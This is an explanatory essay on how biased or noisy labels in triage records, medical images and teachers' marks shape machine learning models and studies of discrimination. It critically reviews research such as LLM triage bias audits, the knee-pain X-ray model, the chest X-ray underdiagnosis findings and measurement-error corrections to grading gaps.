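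The researchers also argue that real differences in illness can't explain the result, because both versions describe the same case. This doesn't quite follow, because the nurses saw the patients and the model has only their records. If women tended to look less ill than men with the same record, the model would learn to rate the female version as less urgent even if the nurses had judged everyone correctly. Guerra-Adames and colleagues are otherwise cautious. They describe their results as hypotheses about nurses' behaviour and doubt that the average effect, about a hundredth of a level in Bordeaux, matters for any individual patient.

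Removing sex from the Boston records and retraining the model eliminated the gap between men's and women's average predicted levels without reducing agreement with the nurses. Hiding the information therefore seems to work for sex in short triage records.

### Race in the wording of notes

Hiding race in longer notes was much harder. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) collected nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and New York. They deleted words that named a patient's race, then trained models to predict it from the remaining text. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two doctors who read ten of the Boston notes guessed correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

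Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others suggested that nurses noticed or wrote different things about Black and White patients. Words for bruises, redness and paleness were clues that a patient was White, although Black patients also bruise. Among married women in Boston, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Phrases such as "very difficult" and "very demanding" were more common in notes on Black patients. Deleting the 25 most revealing words for each race only lowered the AUC in Boston to 0.73.

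Adam and colleagues then simulated the consequences by pairing real notes with an invented condition, equally common in Black and White patients, and biased decisions about treating it. When the simulated doctors treated 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients, a model trained on those decisions recommended treatment for Black patients 3 percentage points less often. When the treatment gap was 30 points, the gap in recommendations was nearly 10. The model had no field for race and could infer it only from the wording of the notes. The experiment shows that bias can pass through the notes, but because the treatment decisions were invented, it does not measure how much does so in any real hospital.

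The Boston patients had about 24 notes each, written over a hospital stay, while a triage record is much shorter. This may be one reason removing sex worked for Guerra-Adames and colleagues. A triage model that also reads a patient's old notes would have many more clues.

### Models that predict what happens later

Developers can train a model to predict later events instead of the nurse's triage level. Sax and colleagues cite one such system that identified patients who needed admission better than the ESI did, and another that accurately predicted both admission and intensive care. Later events can reveal nurses' mistakes. In the Californian data, nurses put some patients at level 3 who had septic shock and needed a ventilator. A model trained on nurses' levels would learn that such patients can wait, an error that training on intensive care would avoid.

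But later events have their own errors:

- **Admission** is a doctor's decision. It can depend on free beds and on whether anyone can look after the patient at home. If doctors admit one group less readily, the model will learn to treat that group as less urgent.
- **Intensive care** leaves less room for discretion, but it is rare (1.3% of visits in the Californian hospitals) and misses many patients who need to see a doctor quickly.
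- **Neither label counts pain.** Suppose two groups each have 100 urgent patients. In the first group, 20 of them are in severe pain but can go home after treatment, and in the second group 40 are. A model that predicted admission perfectly would count 80 patients as urgent in the first group and 60 in the second, even if doctors had admitted everyone who needed it.

Triage also influences the later event. Patients who wait too long may get worse and need admission, which makes the label more accurate, or they may leave, so no doctor records an outcome.

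### Language models without triage training

General-purpose language models can assign a triage level without learning from any hospital's records. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five of these models on 9,346 cases from the Boston database. They wrote a female and a male version of each case, changing the name and sex, and also ran a version without name, age or sex.

| Model | Level differed, sex shown | Level differed, sex hidden | Female version less urgent, per case where the male version was |
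|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

The last column is for cases with sex shown. With name, age and sex hidden, the two versions of a case should be practically the same text, so any difference in triage level comes from the model's inconsistency. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore mostly noise, and the share of changed levels is a poor measure of bias unless researchers also know how often the model gives different levels to the same text. The direction of the changes is more informative. DeepSeek was at least as consistent with sex shown as with sex hidden, but with sex shown it rated the female version as less urgent about twice as often as the male one.

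Hiding the patient's details removed that imbalance in DeepSeek. Telling DeepSeek to ignore demographics hardly helped, leaving the ratio at 2.12, and the same instruction made Mistral's triage levels differ in 34.3% of pairs.

Comparing DeepSeek's ratings with hospital admissions would not have revealed the problem, because the admission rates of women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points at each triage level. If the model underrates women, the women at a given level should be sicker than the men, and doctors should admit them more often. The admission data can't show whether the rates are similar because doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, or because the lower ratings partly reflect a real difference in how often women with such records need admission.

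Other models favour different groups. In the preprint *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (2025), GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt rated female versions as slightly more urgent than male ones, while o3-mini showed no significant difference by sex or race. The published version, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), again examines combinations of sex and race. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes a larger test of nine models, which recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black or homeless. A more urgent rating isn't always better for the patient, since it can lead to unnecessary procedures.

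In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one fact at a time, such as the family's language, to 352 children's cases and told the models to ignore such facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding that the family needed an interpreter changed the triage level in 25.9% of cases, usually to a more urgent one. Adding that the family spoke English changed it in 19.0%, usually to a less urgent one. After further training, mostly on cases with nurses' triage levels, these rates fell to 5.4% and 6.3%. The retrained model still responded to medical facts, and adding that the child was having a seizure moved every case to a more urgent level.

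This stability doesn't show that the model is fair. If nurses had underrated the urgency of Black children's cases in the training data, the model could have learned to underrate the symptoms or wording typical of their records. It would still pass the test, because the added line would not change its levels. To find that kind of error, researchers would have to compare the model's levels with a more accurate measure of urgency than the nurses' levels, separately for each group.

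### Better levels and scores

Experts can review the triage levels that nurses assign. Lee and colleagues' preprint includes a Korean dataset in which three experts relabelled each case afterwards. This can correct a hurried nurse's mistakes, but the experts still depend on what the nurse wrote down, so they can't restore a woman's pain score if the nurse left it out.

A simpler improvement would be to record a pain score for every patient who can give one. Letting patients enter the number themselves would prevent staff from lowering it, though the nurse would still decide how much weight to give it. The current manual, the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), has a new section on how racism, bias and stigma can distort triage. Sax and colleagues, whose data come from triage under the previous version, call for studies of whether the new one makes triage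 more accurate and equal.

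## Doctors' readings of X-rays and skin photographs

Software that reads medical images usually learns from labels based on doctors' judgement, so it can learn doctors' mistakes along with their skill. When doctors grade knee X-rays, they may assess too few of the features that cause pain.

### The grade for knee X-rays

In osteoarthritis, the cartilage in a joint wears down, and the bones may rub together and grow spurs. Doctors usually grade the damage to a knee with the *Kellgren-Lawrence scale*.

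| Grade | Bony spurs | Space between the bones | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal | None |
| 1 | Possible | Doubtful narrowing | None |
| 2 | Definite | Possible narrowing | None |
| 3 | Moderate | Definite narrowing | Some hardening of the bone, possible deformity |
| 4 | Large | Marked narrowing | Severe hardening, definite deformity |

On the Kellgren-Lawrence scale for X-rays, a knee counts as having osteoarthritis from grade 2 upwards. Jonas Kellgren and John Lawrence published the scale in 1957, after Kellgren had studied rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England. They tested it on 510 X-rays of various joints from 85 townspeople aged 55 to 64, according to *Classifications in Brief* (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016). The World Health Organization accepted it for population studies in 1961 (date from Radiopaedia's *Kellgren and Lawrence system for classification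 of osteoarthritis*). A large American study in Framingham used the scale in the 1980s and had no Black or Hispanic participants. By 2016, some insurers required the grade before they would approve a knee replacement.

The scale has weaknesses for all patients. It misses cartilage loss in knees that have grown no spurs, and it doesn't cover the joint behind the kneecap. Kohn and colleagues describe a comparison of the grades with what surgeons saw through a camera inside the joint. The correlation was only 0.30 for the ordinary front-view X-ray and 0.42 for an X-ray of the bent knee, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

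### Training on the patient's pain

Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays received the same severity grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the same damage hurt more, or the grade might miss damage that is more common in Black patients' knees. In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues tested the second explanation by training a model to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays.

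The researchers used data from 4,172 Americans who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. The patients answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, which gave a score for each knee from 0 (worst) to 100. These answers were recorded directly, whereas many pain scores in emergency departments are recorded through a nurse. The researchers trained the model on 25,049 observations and tested it on 11,320 from other patients.

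Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than everyone else's. To see how much of this gap a measure of damage accounts for, the researchers fitted

pain score = a + b × severity + c × Black

where c is the gap that remains between people with equally severe damage. They did this once with the Kellgren-Lawrence grade as the severity and once with the model's prediction. They repeated the analysis for patients with incomes under $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

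| Patients compared with the rest | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same grade | Gap at the same model prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower-income patients | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Patients without a degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounts for 9% of the racial gap and the model's prediction for 43%. Among patients who also had MRI scans, which show soft tissue as well as bone, radiologists' readings of those scans accounted for no more of the gap than the grade did.

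Pierson and colleagues then simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with both severe pain and severe damage. When they measured damage by the grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they used the model's prediction instead, keeping the total number of knees counted as severely damaged the same, 22% qualified. The simulation doesn't show that more Black patients should have surgery. The researchers didn't observe surgeons' decisions, which also depend on other things, and nobody has tested whether a knee replacement relieves pain in people whose knee damage is severe according to the model but not the grade.

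*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* singles out the study because its authors built a model to remedy a disparity, whereas most researchers in the field look for disparities that models cause.

### Are the pain scores any better?

Pain scores are also labels, and people may use the same scale differently. Suppose Black patients rated the same pain 5 points worse than other patients did. If the X-rays contained no information about race, the model could not learn that 5-point difference. It would remain in the unexplained part of the gap, so the model's 43% would understate the share of the real difference in pain that it could explain. Random error in the scores would make the model less accurate overall but wouldn't create a difference between groups.

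The objection is more serious if the model can detect race, as other models can from chest X-rays. It could then predict worse scores for Black patients whatever their knees looked like. Pierson and colleagues found that the predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race, income and education. This shows the model learned something about knees, but not how much of the 43% comes from what it learned about them.

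In a more helpful experiment, they trained a model on a dataset that excluded all Black patients, so it could not learn to associate Black patients' knees with worse scores. The model still accounted for roughly 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. It is therefore hard to attribute this 20% to a difference in how Black and White patients answer questions. Models trained on equally large datasets that included Black patients accounted for about 45% of the gap on average. The increase may reflect damage that is more common in Black patients, or the models may partly be recognising race.

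The predictions were also tested against later grades, which don't depend on anyone's report of pain. Among knees with the same initial grade, those with more severe predictions tended to have a worse grade later.

Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020), in *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, checked pain reports against physical performance. People who reported more knee pain walked more slowly, had weaker legs and were more likely to have a knee replacement later. The knee replacements are weak evidence, since surgeons rely on what patients tell them. The study compares people by education, so it can't rule out a difference in reporting between races. It found that physically demanding work and obesity each explained about a third of the difference in knee pain between more and less educated people, while psychological factors explained little. This is compatible with Pierson and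 colleagues' result, because demanding work and obesity could damage a knee in ways the grade misses.

Slides on the National Academies website summarize the knee study's reasoning: if the image predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. This slightly oversimplifies, because an X-ray also contains hints about things like a patient's weight, though the model still outperformed the grade among people of similar weight. The study was not conclusive, although an article by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes it as an attempt to answer the question "definitively". More than half of the racial gap remained, and the model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade. But the study is good evidence that some of the pain doctors might have attributed to stress has a physical cause that shows on the X-ray.

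### Skin diagnoses by eye and by biopsy

Skin disease has a better reference standard than pain because doctors can do a biopsy, removing a piece of tissue for a pathologist to examine. But many collections of skin photographs rely on diagnoses not confirmed by biopsy. One of the most widely used, Fitzpatrick17k, has nearly 17,000 images and is named after the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (the lightest skin) to type VI (the darkest). According to *FEDD* (2023), more than 30% of the collection's disease labels are unreliable, and it has 3.6 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin.

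Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues assembled a smaller collection in which every diagnosis was confirmed by biopsy, and described it in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022). It has 656 images of 78 diseases. *DDI-CoCo* (2024) reports that 208 show light skin, 241 medium skin and 207 dark skin.

The leading skin models of the time did worse on these images than in their developers' own tests, especially on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists who looked at the images also did worse on both. Dermatologists often supply the labels for such models, and only a biopsy would reveal a cancer that both the dermatologist and the model miss.

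After further training on the biopsy-confirmed images, the models did about as well on dark skin as on light. This doesn't establish that the old labels had caused the gap, because the new training provided both more reliable labels and many more pictures of dark skin. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one model on these images with the biopsy results and another on the same images with dermatologists' guesses.

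But biopsy results are selective labels, since they exist only for lesions that a doctor chose to biopsy. If doctors are slower to biopsy dark skin, the cancers they find there may be larger or more obvious than those on light skin, and a model's results on them will overstate its accuracy. *FEDD* also notes that many of the lesions are visually ambiguous, so part of the drop in performance from the developers' own tests may only reflect harder images. An earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), lists the small sample among its limitations.

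### Doctors' accuracy with and without AI

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues measured doctors' own accuracy in an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors. The experiment used 364 photographs of 46 diseases, mostly rashes. Doctors could type up to three diagnoses for each photograph. The main analysis covers the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care doctors who correctly diagnosed an easy case of acne at the start and then completed at least ten images.

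Dermatologists had the right disease among their three answers 38% of the time, and primary care doctors 19%. These figures are low partly because the doctors had one picture and no patient to question. Across all participants, including trainees and other doctors, accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on dark skin (types V and VI) than on lighter skin. The dermatologists' first answers were 5 points less accurate on dark skin, but the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant when any of their three answers counted. Primary care doctors who mostly saw White patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin.

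Some diseases were much harder to recognise on dark skin. The Lyme disease rash is typically a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but on darker skin it can look brown, black or purple. Dermatologists' first answers for Lyme disease were 20 points less accurate on dark skin.

The doctors also said whether they would refer the patient for a biopsy. Dermatologists were less likely to refer dark-skinned patients than light-skinned ones when the disease was cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, and more likely when it was eczema. If they do the same in clinics, a collection of biopsied lesions will contain too few of these lymphomas and too many cases of eczema on dark skin.

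After giving their own answer, the doctors saw a suggestion from an AI model and could add it to their list, make it their first answer or ignore it. The basic model was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on all skin tones. Its suggestions raised the accuracy of dermatologists' first answers on the eight main diseases from 27% to 36%, and that of primary care doctors from 13% to 22%. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted every suggestion, but the comparison favors the model because it chose among nine possible answers and the doctors were not given those options.

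With the model's help, primary care doctors' diagnoses improved less for dark skin than for light skin, which widened the gap between them by 5 points. The gap did not change significantly among dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about dark skin to tell which of the model's suggestions they can rule out. A hospital that tested only the model would have found it fair and missed the difference that arose when doctors used it.

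The experiment scored doctors' diagnoses against image labels, not biopsy results. The images came from sources such as textbooks and atlases, and three dermatologists helped to check the labels. If the labels are less accurate for dark skin, some of the diagnoses marked wrong on those images were correct, and the real gap is smaller than 4 points. Groh and colleagues think mislabelled images can't explain the low accuracy overall.

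### What newer skin models show

The models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested are now several generations old. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tested four others on the same 656 images. One was a network trained on skin cancer images, and two, DermLIP and MONET, were general dermatology models trained on a wide range of skin images and text. The fourth, DINOv3, is a general vision model with no training in dermatology. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's output without changing the model itself.

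The models' accuracy in telling malignant from benign lesions differed by 10 to 18 percentage points between the best and worst skin-tone groups, but neither lighter nor darker skin consistently had lower accuracy. The cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. A change of disease seemed to affect accuracy more than skin tone did. On a second set of photographs, mainly of rashes and infections, the cancer-trained model's accuracy fell from 62% to 21%, and DermLIP's from 52% to 36%.

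Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases are a bigger problem than skin tone. I am cautious about the skin-tone part because each skin-tone group in the test had only 55 to 77 images. If a model were 65% accurate in all three groups, with 65 images in each, chance would put the best and worst groups about 10 percentage points apart on average. The results are therefore compatible with no gap or with one large enough to worry about. The comparison between the two effects is also rough, because one test had two possible answers and the other had seven.

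Still, the study identifies a problem with the older findings. Patients with dark skin may have diseases that are missing from the training data, and a model can fail to recognise them for that reason. In that case, adding more photographs of skin cancer on dark skin would not help the model recognise eczema.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray models need hundreds of thousands of images, too many for doctors to label one by one. Developers instead use software to extract labels from radiologists' reports. An error in the label can come from the radiologist or from the software.

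Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three public collections of chest X-rays, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The collections hold a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. The researchers measured how often a model predicted "no finding" for someone whose label listed a disease. They call this false negative rate for disease in general "under-diagnosis".

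In the Boston data, under-diagnosis was more common among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often worse for patients in two of these groups. For example, the model missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. Women and younger patients also fared worst in the Stanford data. Men and patients over 80 fared worst in the NIH data, but that hospital admits only people with illnesses it is studying, and the test included few patients over 80.

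The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that noise alone can't explain this, because it would have raised both kinds of error. They take the pattern as a sign that the models amplify doctors' existing under-diagnosis of these patients.

In a 2022 critique, Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker replied that the experiment could not establish this. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they share any errors in those collections. Without knowing those errors, nobody can tell how much of the measured gap comes from the model.

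A hypothetical example shows how labelling errors could create such a gap. Two groups each have 200 ill patients, and the model detects 160 in each, so its true miss rate is 20% in both. In the second group, the labelling software misreads some reports and marks 50 healthy patients as ill. The model correctly classifies 45 of them as healthy, but these are counted as misses. Its measured miss rate in that group is therefore 34% (85 of 250). Errors can also hide a gap if radiologists and the model miss the same disease.

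Differences between the patients can produce the same pattern even when every label is correct. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups 90% of people with clear signs on the X-ray are ill, as are 40% of those with faint signs and 5% of those with no signs. A model that has learned these exact rates and flags everyone with a risk above 50% will flag only the people with clear signs.

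| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs | 400 | 100 |
| Faint signs | 200 | 200 |
| No signs | 400 | 700 |
| People who are ill | 460 | 205 |
| Ill people the model misses | 22% | 56% |
| Healthy people the model flags | 7% | 1% |
| Ill people among those the model calls healthy | 17% | 13% |

The younger group has more missed disease and fewer false alarms, as in the real data, even though the model treats identical X-rays identically and every label is correct. The last row also resembles the real results. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report that among patients the model called healthy, young patients were less likely to be ill than older patients, and women were less likely to be ill than men. They attribute this to the lower rate of disease in young patients and women. Age could also account for some of the racial gap, since White patients in the study of emergency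 laboratory testing were typically older than Black patients.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism in their 2021 paper. They acknowledge that their labels may already contain doctors' biases, and that nobody had checked whether the labelling software works equally well for all groups. They also argue that unequal under-diagnosis is harmful even when disease is rarer in the group that is under-diagnosed more often. That is a fair point about the example above, because an ill member of the younger group is more than twice as likely to be sent away, and she doesn't benefit from most of her group being healthy.

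But it still doesn't show that the models amplify doctors' bias. To show that, researchers would need to know who was really ill, for instance from CT scans of a random sample of patients in each group. In the study, the models labelled patients healthy when their records did not, and they did this more often for several under-served groups. The cause could be biased reports, misread reports, a different mix of illness or some combination of these.

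### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with labels they are willing to trust and adding errors in a known way. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), including Glocker, one of the critics of the chest study, did this with mammograms in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*. Radiologists assign each mammogram a density from A (mostly fatty tissue) to D (mostly dense tissue), and their model had to tell A and B from C and D.

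The images were grouped by the maker of the machine that took them. Hologic machines took 89% of the images, GE machines 8.3% and Fujifilm machines 2.7%. A model could identify the maker from an image without error. For comparison, the researchers also divided the images at random into three equal groups, which no model could distinguish. In one group at a time, they relabelled the images of 30% of the patients in category C as "not dense".

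They set the cut-off using validation images, a separate set for tuning, so that the model flagged 10% of those labelled "not dense". They did this once with correct validation labels and once with labels damaged in the same way as the training labels. Then they tested the model on correct labels. The table shows the share of dense images it flagged in the group with the label errors.

| Group with the errors | No errors added | Errors in training, cut-off set on correct labels | Errors in training, cut-off set on damaged labels |
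|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

When the errors were in a random third of the images, the model could not associate them with that third, so it gave lower scores to dense images in all three groups. A cut-off set on correct labels compensated for this because scores had fallen together in every group. With a cut-off set on damaged labels, recognition fell to about 83% in all three groups, including the two whose labels were correct.

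The Fujifilm errors mostly harmed the Fujifilm group. The model could distinguish those images from the others, so it learned to give them lower scores and barely changed the scores of the rest. Correct validation labels helped very little because the cut-off depends mainly on the Hologic images, which are far more numerous. The GE results are similar.

For Hologic images, the result depended almost entirely on the validation labels. After the relabelling, about a fifth of the Hologic images marked "not dense" were actually dense. If the model classified them as dense, they counted as false alarms. To keep false alarms at 10%, the cut-off had to rise until the model missed about half of the dense Hologic images. It also missed more of the dense images from the other two makers.

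If these results for machines also apply to people, the Fujifilm case is the troubling one for minorities. Stanley and colleagues note that models can recognise patients' self-reported race almost perfectly from chest X-rays. Label errors in a small racial group would then mostly hurt that group, and a developer who checked the overall results would hardly notice. In the Fujifilm experiment, the model still recognised 91.4% of dense Hologic images, about the same as before. Ceccon and colleagues' experiments on other data support this concern, because wrong labels did the most damage there when other features revealed who belonged to the group.

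The experiment tested one error rate in one direction and assumed that the original density labels were right, though radiologists often disagree about categories B and C. Its errors also fell at random within category C. Real mistakes probably cluster on the images that are hardest to read, which might make those mistakes easier for a model to learn.

A separate cut-off for Fujifilm images, set on correct labels, might recover much of the loss. It would be simple to introduce because every image file can record the machine. Separate cut-offs for groups of patients would be harder to introduce. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that racial categories have unclear boundaries, that the number of cut-offs multiplies once race, sex and age are combined, and that the smallest groups have too few patients to set a cut-off reliably. A clinic would also need correct labels for some patients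 in every group, and it lacks correct labels for chest X-rays.

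## Teachers' marks compared with blind marking

Researchers can test directly whether a student's background affects marks by giving teachers identical work under different names. Any consistent difference in the marks must then come from the names. To study real marks, researchers usually compare them with blind test results, but this comparison can make a fair teacher look biased.

### The same work under different names

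Hanna and Linden (2012), in *Discrimination in Grading*, tested the effect of caste on marks in an Indian city. They invited 69 children aged 7 to 14 to sit an exam in maths, Hindi and art. The top scorer in each of two age groups would win 2,500 rupees, more than half of the parents' monthly income. The researchers removed the children's details, photocopied the exams and added cover sheets with a randomly chosen name, caste, sex and age. They paid 120 local teachers to mark 25 copies each. On average, 43 teachers marked each child's exam.

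Papers with a lower-caste cover sheet got marks about 0.08 standard deviations (at most 1.5 percentage points) lower than papers that appeared to come from the highest caste. This difference shrank to 0.03 standard deviations when Hanna and Linden also adjusted for the mark a member of their team had given each paper without seeing a cover sheet. The papers differed much more by the children's actual caste. Those written by lower-caste children scored 0.41 standard deviations lower, whatever the cover sheet said.

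The penalty was larger for papers that teachers marked early. Hanna and Linden think the teachers were unsure at first how marks should be distributed and used caste to guess where a child belonged, as the employer does in Phelps's model. If teachers had simply disliked lower castes, they should have marked them down from the first paper to the last. The penalty came from lower-caste teachers, with no sign of one among upper-caste teachers. It was no smaller in maths, because teachers could decide how much credit to give for a partly correct answer.

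In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn describes a similar experiment he ran with 1,549 American teachers. They read a short story in a child's handwriting, supposedly by a seven- or eight-year-old boy, about his weekend. The boy called his brother Dashawn in one version, which suggested a Black author, and Connor in the other, which suggested a white one. Teachers first rated the writing on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", without being told what those levels meant. About 35% of those who saw "Connor" rated the story at grade level or above, compared with 30% of those who saw "Dashawn" (a gap of 4.7 percentage points before rounding).

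The same teachers then used a *rubric*, a list of specific criteria for each mark. Its four levels ranged from failing to recount an event to giving a well-elaborated account of one. This time about 37% of teachers in each group chose one of the top two levels.

The result is promising, but it doesn't prove that the rubric removed the bias. Teachers always used the rubric second, after they had already read and rated the story once. The rubric also had fewer levels than the first scale and covered only one skill, whereas the first scale was vague and left teachers to decide how much spelling, organisation and creativity should count. If half of the teachers saw each version, the margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so the first gap is barely larger than chance could explain, and a bias of a few points could have remained with the rubric.

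In Quinn's exploratory results, white teachers were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the "Dashawn" version as at grade level, while teachers of colour showed no such gap. The Indian results were the opposite, with teachers from the disadvantaged group marking down that group's students. Teachers' scores on a test of unconscious racial associations did not predict how they marked, though fewer than half of them had a valid score.

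Teachers who mark fairly may still discriminate in other decisions, so checking marks alone can miss bias. In a French experiment in 2025, 631 teachers marked an essay and recommended an academic track for its author, whose name suggested either French or North African origin. According to the preliminary findings in *Can Racial Bias in Teachers' Decisions Be Reduced?*, the marks did not differ by origin, but the teachers saw less potential in the students with North African names and discriminated against them when recommending a track.

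Experiments that change only the name on a piece of work measure how the name affects the mark. They are less informative about ordinary classrooms, where teachers have known their students for months. Exam boards can hide names from outside markers, but a class teacher usually knows whose work it is.

### Comparing marks with a blind test

To study real marks, researchers often look for students who did equally well on a blind test, and then check whether teachers gave one group lower marks. The usual model has the same form as the one for knee pain:

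teacher's mark = a + b × test score + c × group

where c is the gap in marks between the groups among students with the same test score. Many studies have treated a gap of this kind as evidence of biased teachers.

This interpretation assumes that the mark and the test measure the same skill, but often they don't. School grades in Germany depend about equally on written exams and class participation. A group that speaks up more often can therefore get higher grades than another group with the same test scores, even without any bias in the marking.

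The interpretation also assumes that the test measures the skill equally well in every group. For example, a reading passage about a sport that some children do not know could lower their scores even if they read as well as the others. A teacher who judged those children correctly would then seem to favour them.

Even a test that meets both conditions contains noise, because students guess, sleep badly or happen to get the questions they revised. Good and bad luck cancel out in each group's average, but not when researchers compare students with the same score.

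### Why a fair teacher can look biased

Suppose the average skill is 60 in group A and 50 in group B, and the test has a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Chance is equally kind to both groups, so their average test scores are also 60 and 50. The formula for the best estimate of a person's true value then gives the expected skill of a student who scores X:

Group A: 60 + 0.8 × (X − 60) = 12 + 0.8 × X

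Group B: 50 + 0.8 × (X − 50) = 10 + 0.8 × X

At any given score, students in group A have on average 2 points more skill than students in group B. For example, among students who score 55, the average skill is 56 in group A and 54 in group B. Students in group A are more likely to have got that score on a bad day, and students in group B on a good day.

Now suppose the teacher knows every student's skill exactly and gives a mark equal to it. Among students with the same test score, those in group B will get marks 2 points lower on average. A researcher who fits the usual model will find this gap and may conclude that the teacher is biased against group B.

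The false gap is

(1 − reliability) × difference in average skill = (1 − 0.8) × 10 = 2

It disappears if the test measures skill without error or if the groups have the same average skill. Random errors in the teacher's marks do not produce it, because they cancel out in the average marks at each test score. Only random errors in the test produce it, because researchers use test scores to decide which students are comparable.

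Van Huizen, Jacobs and Oosterveen (2025), in *Teacher bias or measurement error?*, give the general formula:

measured gap = true gap + γ × δ × (1 − λ)

Here γ is how much the teacher's judgement rises with each point of skill, δ is the difference in skill between the groups, and λ is the test's reliability among students from the same group. They also prove that a common adjustment, which some testing programmes use to allow for noise, doesn't help. It pulls every student's score towards the overall average. In the example, group A's scores should move towards 60 and group B's towards 50. Moving both towards a shared average of 55 leaves the false gap as large as before.

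### What correction does to the gaps

In the Netherlands, primary school teachers recommend a secondary school track when children are about 12. Secondary schools generally can't place a child in a higher track than the teacher recommends, and about 70% of students are still in the same track four years later. In 2016, the schools inspectorate reported that children from poorer or less educated families got lower recommendations than others with the same test scores. The report contributed to a long public debate about teacher bias.

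Van Huizen and colleagues examined the records of 148,019 Dutch students. Teachers recommended about half of them for at least the *havo* track, which leads to higher education. Among students with the same score on a test at the end of the previous school year, the share who received this recommendation was 2.8 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of parental income (about €38,000 a year).

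To correct this figure, the researchers needed to know how noisy the test was. They used each student's result from an earlier test in the same school year. A student's luck on one day should be unrelated to luck on another, so the earlier score can predict the later one only through skill. This method, in which a second measurement serves as an *instrumental variable*, gave a reliability of 0.88, which is high for a school test. Putting the corrected estimates into the formula gives a false gap of

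0.433 × 0.229 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points, which leaves a gap of 1.6 points. A second method, which used test results from several earlier years, put the reliability at 0.90 and the remaining gap at 1.8 points. Noise in the test therefore accounts for 35% to 43% of the original gap, depending on the method.

The rest need not be bias, because Dutch teachers are supposed to consider motivation, attitude and behaviour as well as test results, and these may differ by family background. The instrumental-variable method also has a weakness, since it assumes that every student's skill changed by the same amount between the two tests. Progress differed very little by income but somewhat more by migration background. The method based on several years of results relies on a weaker assumption and gives a similar answer, which is reassuring.

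In North Carolina, the same kind of correction reversed the result. Zhu (2024), in *New Findings on Racial Bias in Teachers’ Evaluations of Student Achievement*, used records of state school students in grades 3 to 8 from 2007 to 2013. Near the end of each year, teachers rated students' mastery of maths and reading from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 counted as proficient. Teachers gave these ratings before seeing the state test results and were told to judge only mastery. The ratings had no direct consequences for anyone.

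Zhu compared Black and White students in the same class, adjusting for sex and economic disadvantage. She corrected her estimates using five instruments, including a student's score in the other subject and scores from one or two years earlier. The table shows the range of the corrected estimates.

| Gap among students with equal test scores | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: recommended for *havo* or higher, per standard deviation of parental income | +2.8 points | +1.6 to +1.8 points |
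| North Carolina: rated proficient in maths, Black minus White | −0.4 points | +1.8 to +2.7 points |
| North Carolina: rated proficient in reading, Black minus White | −2.0 points | +0.6 to +3.2 points |

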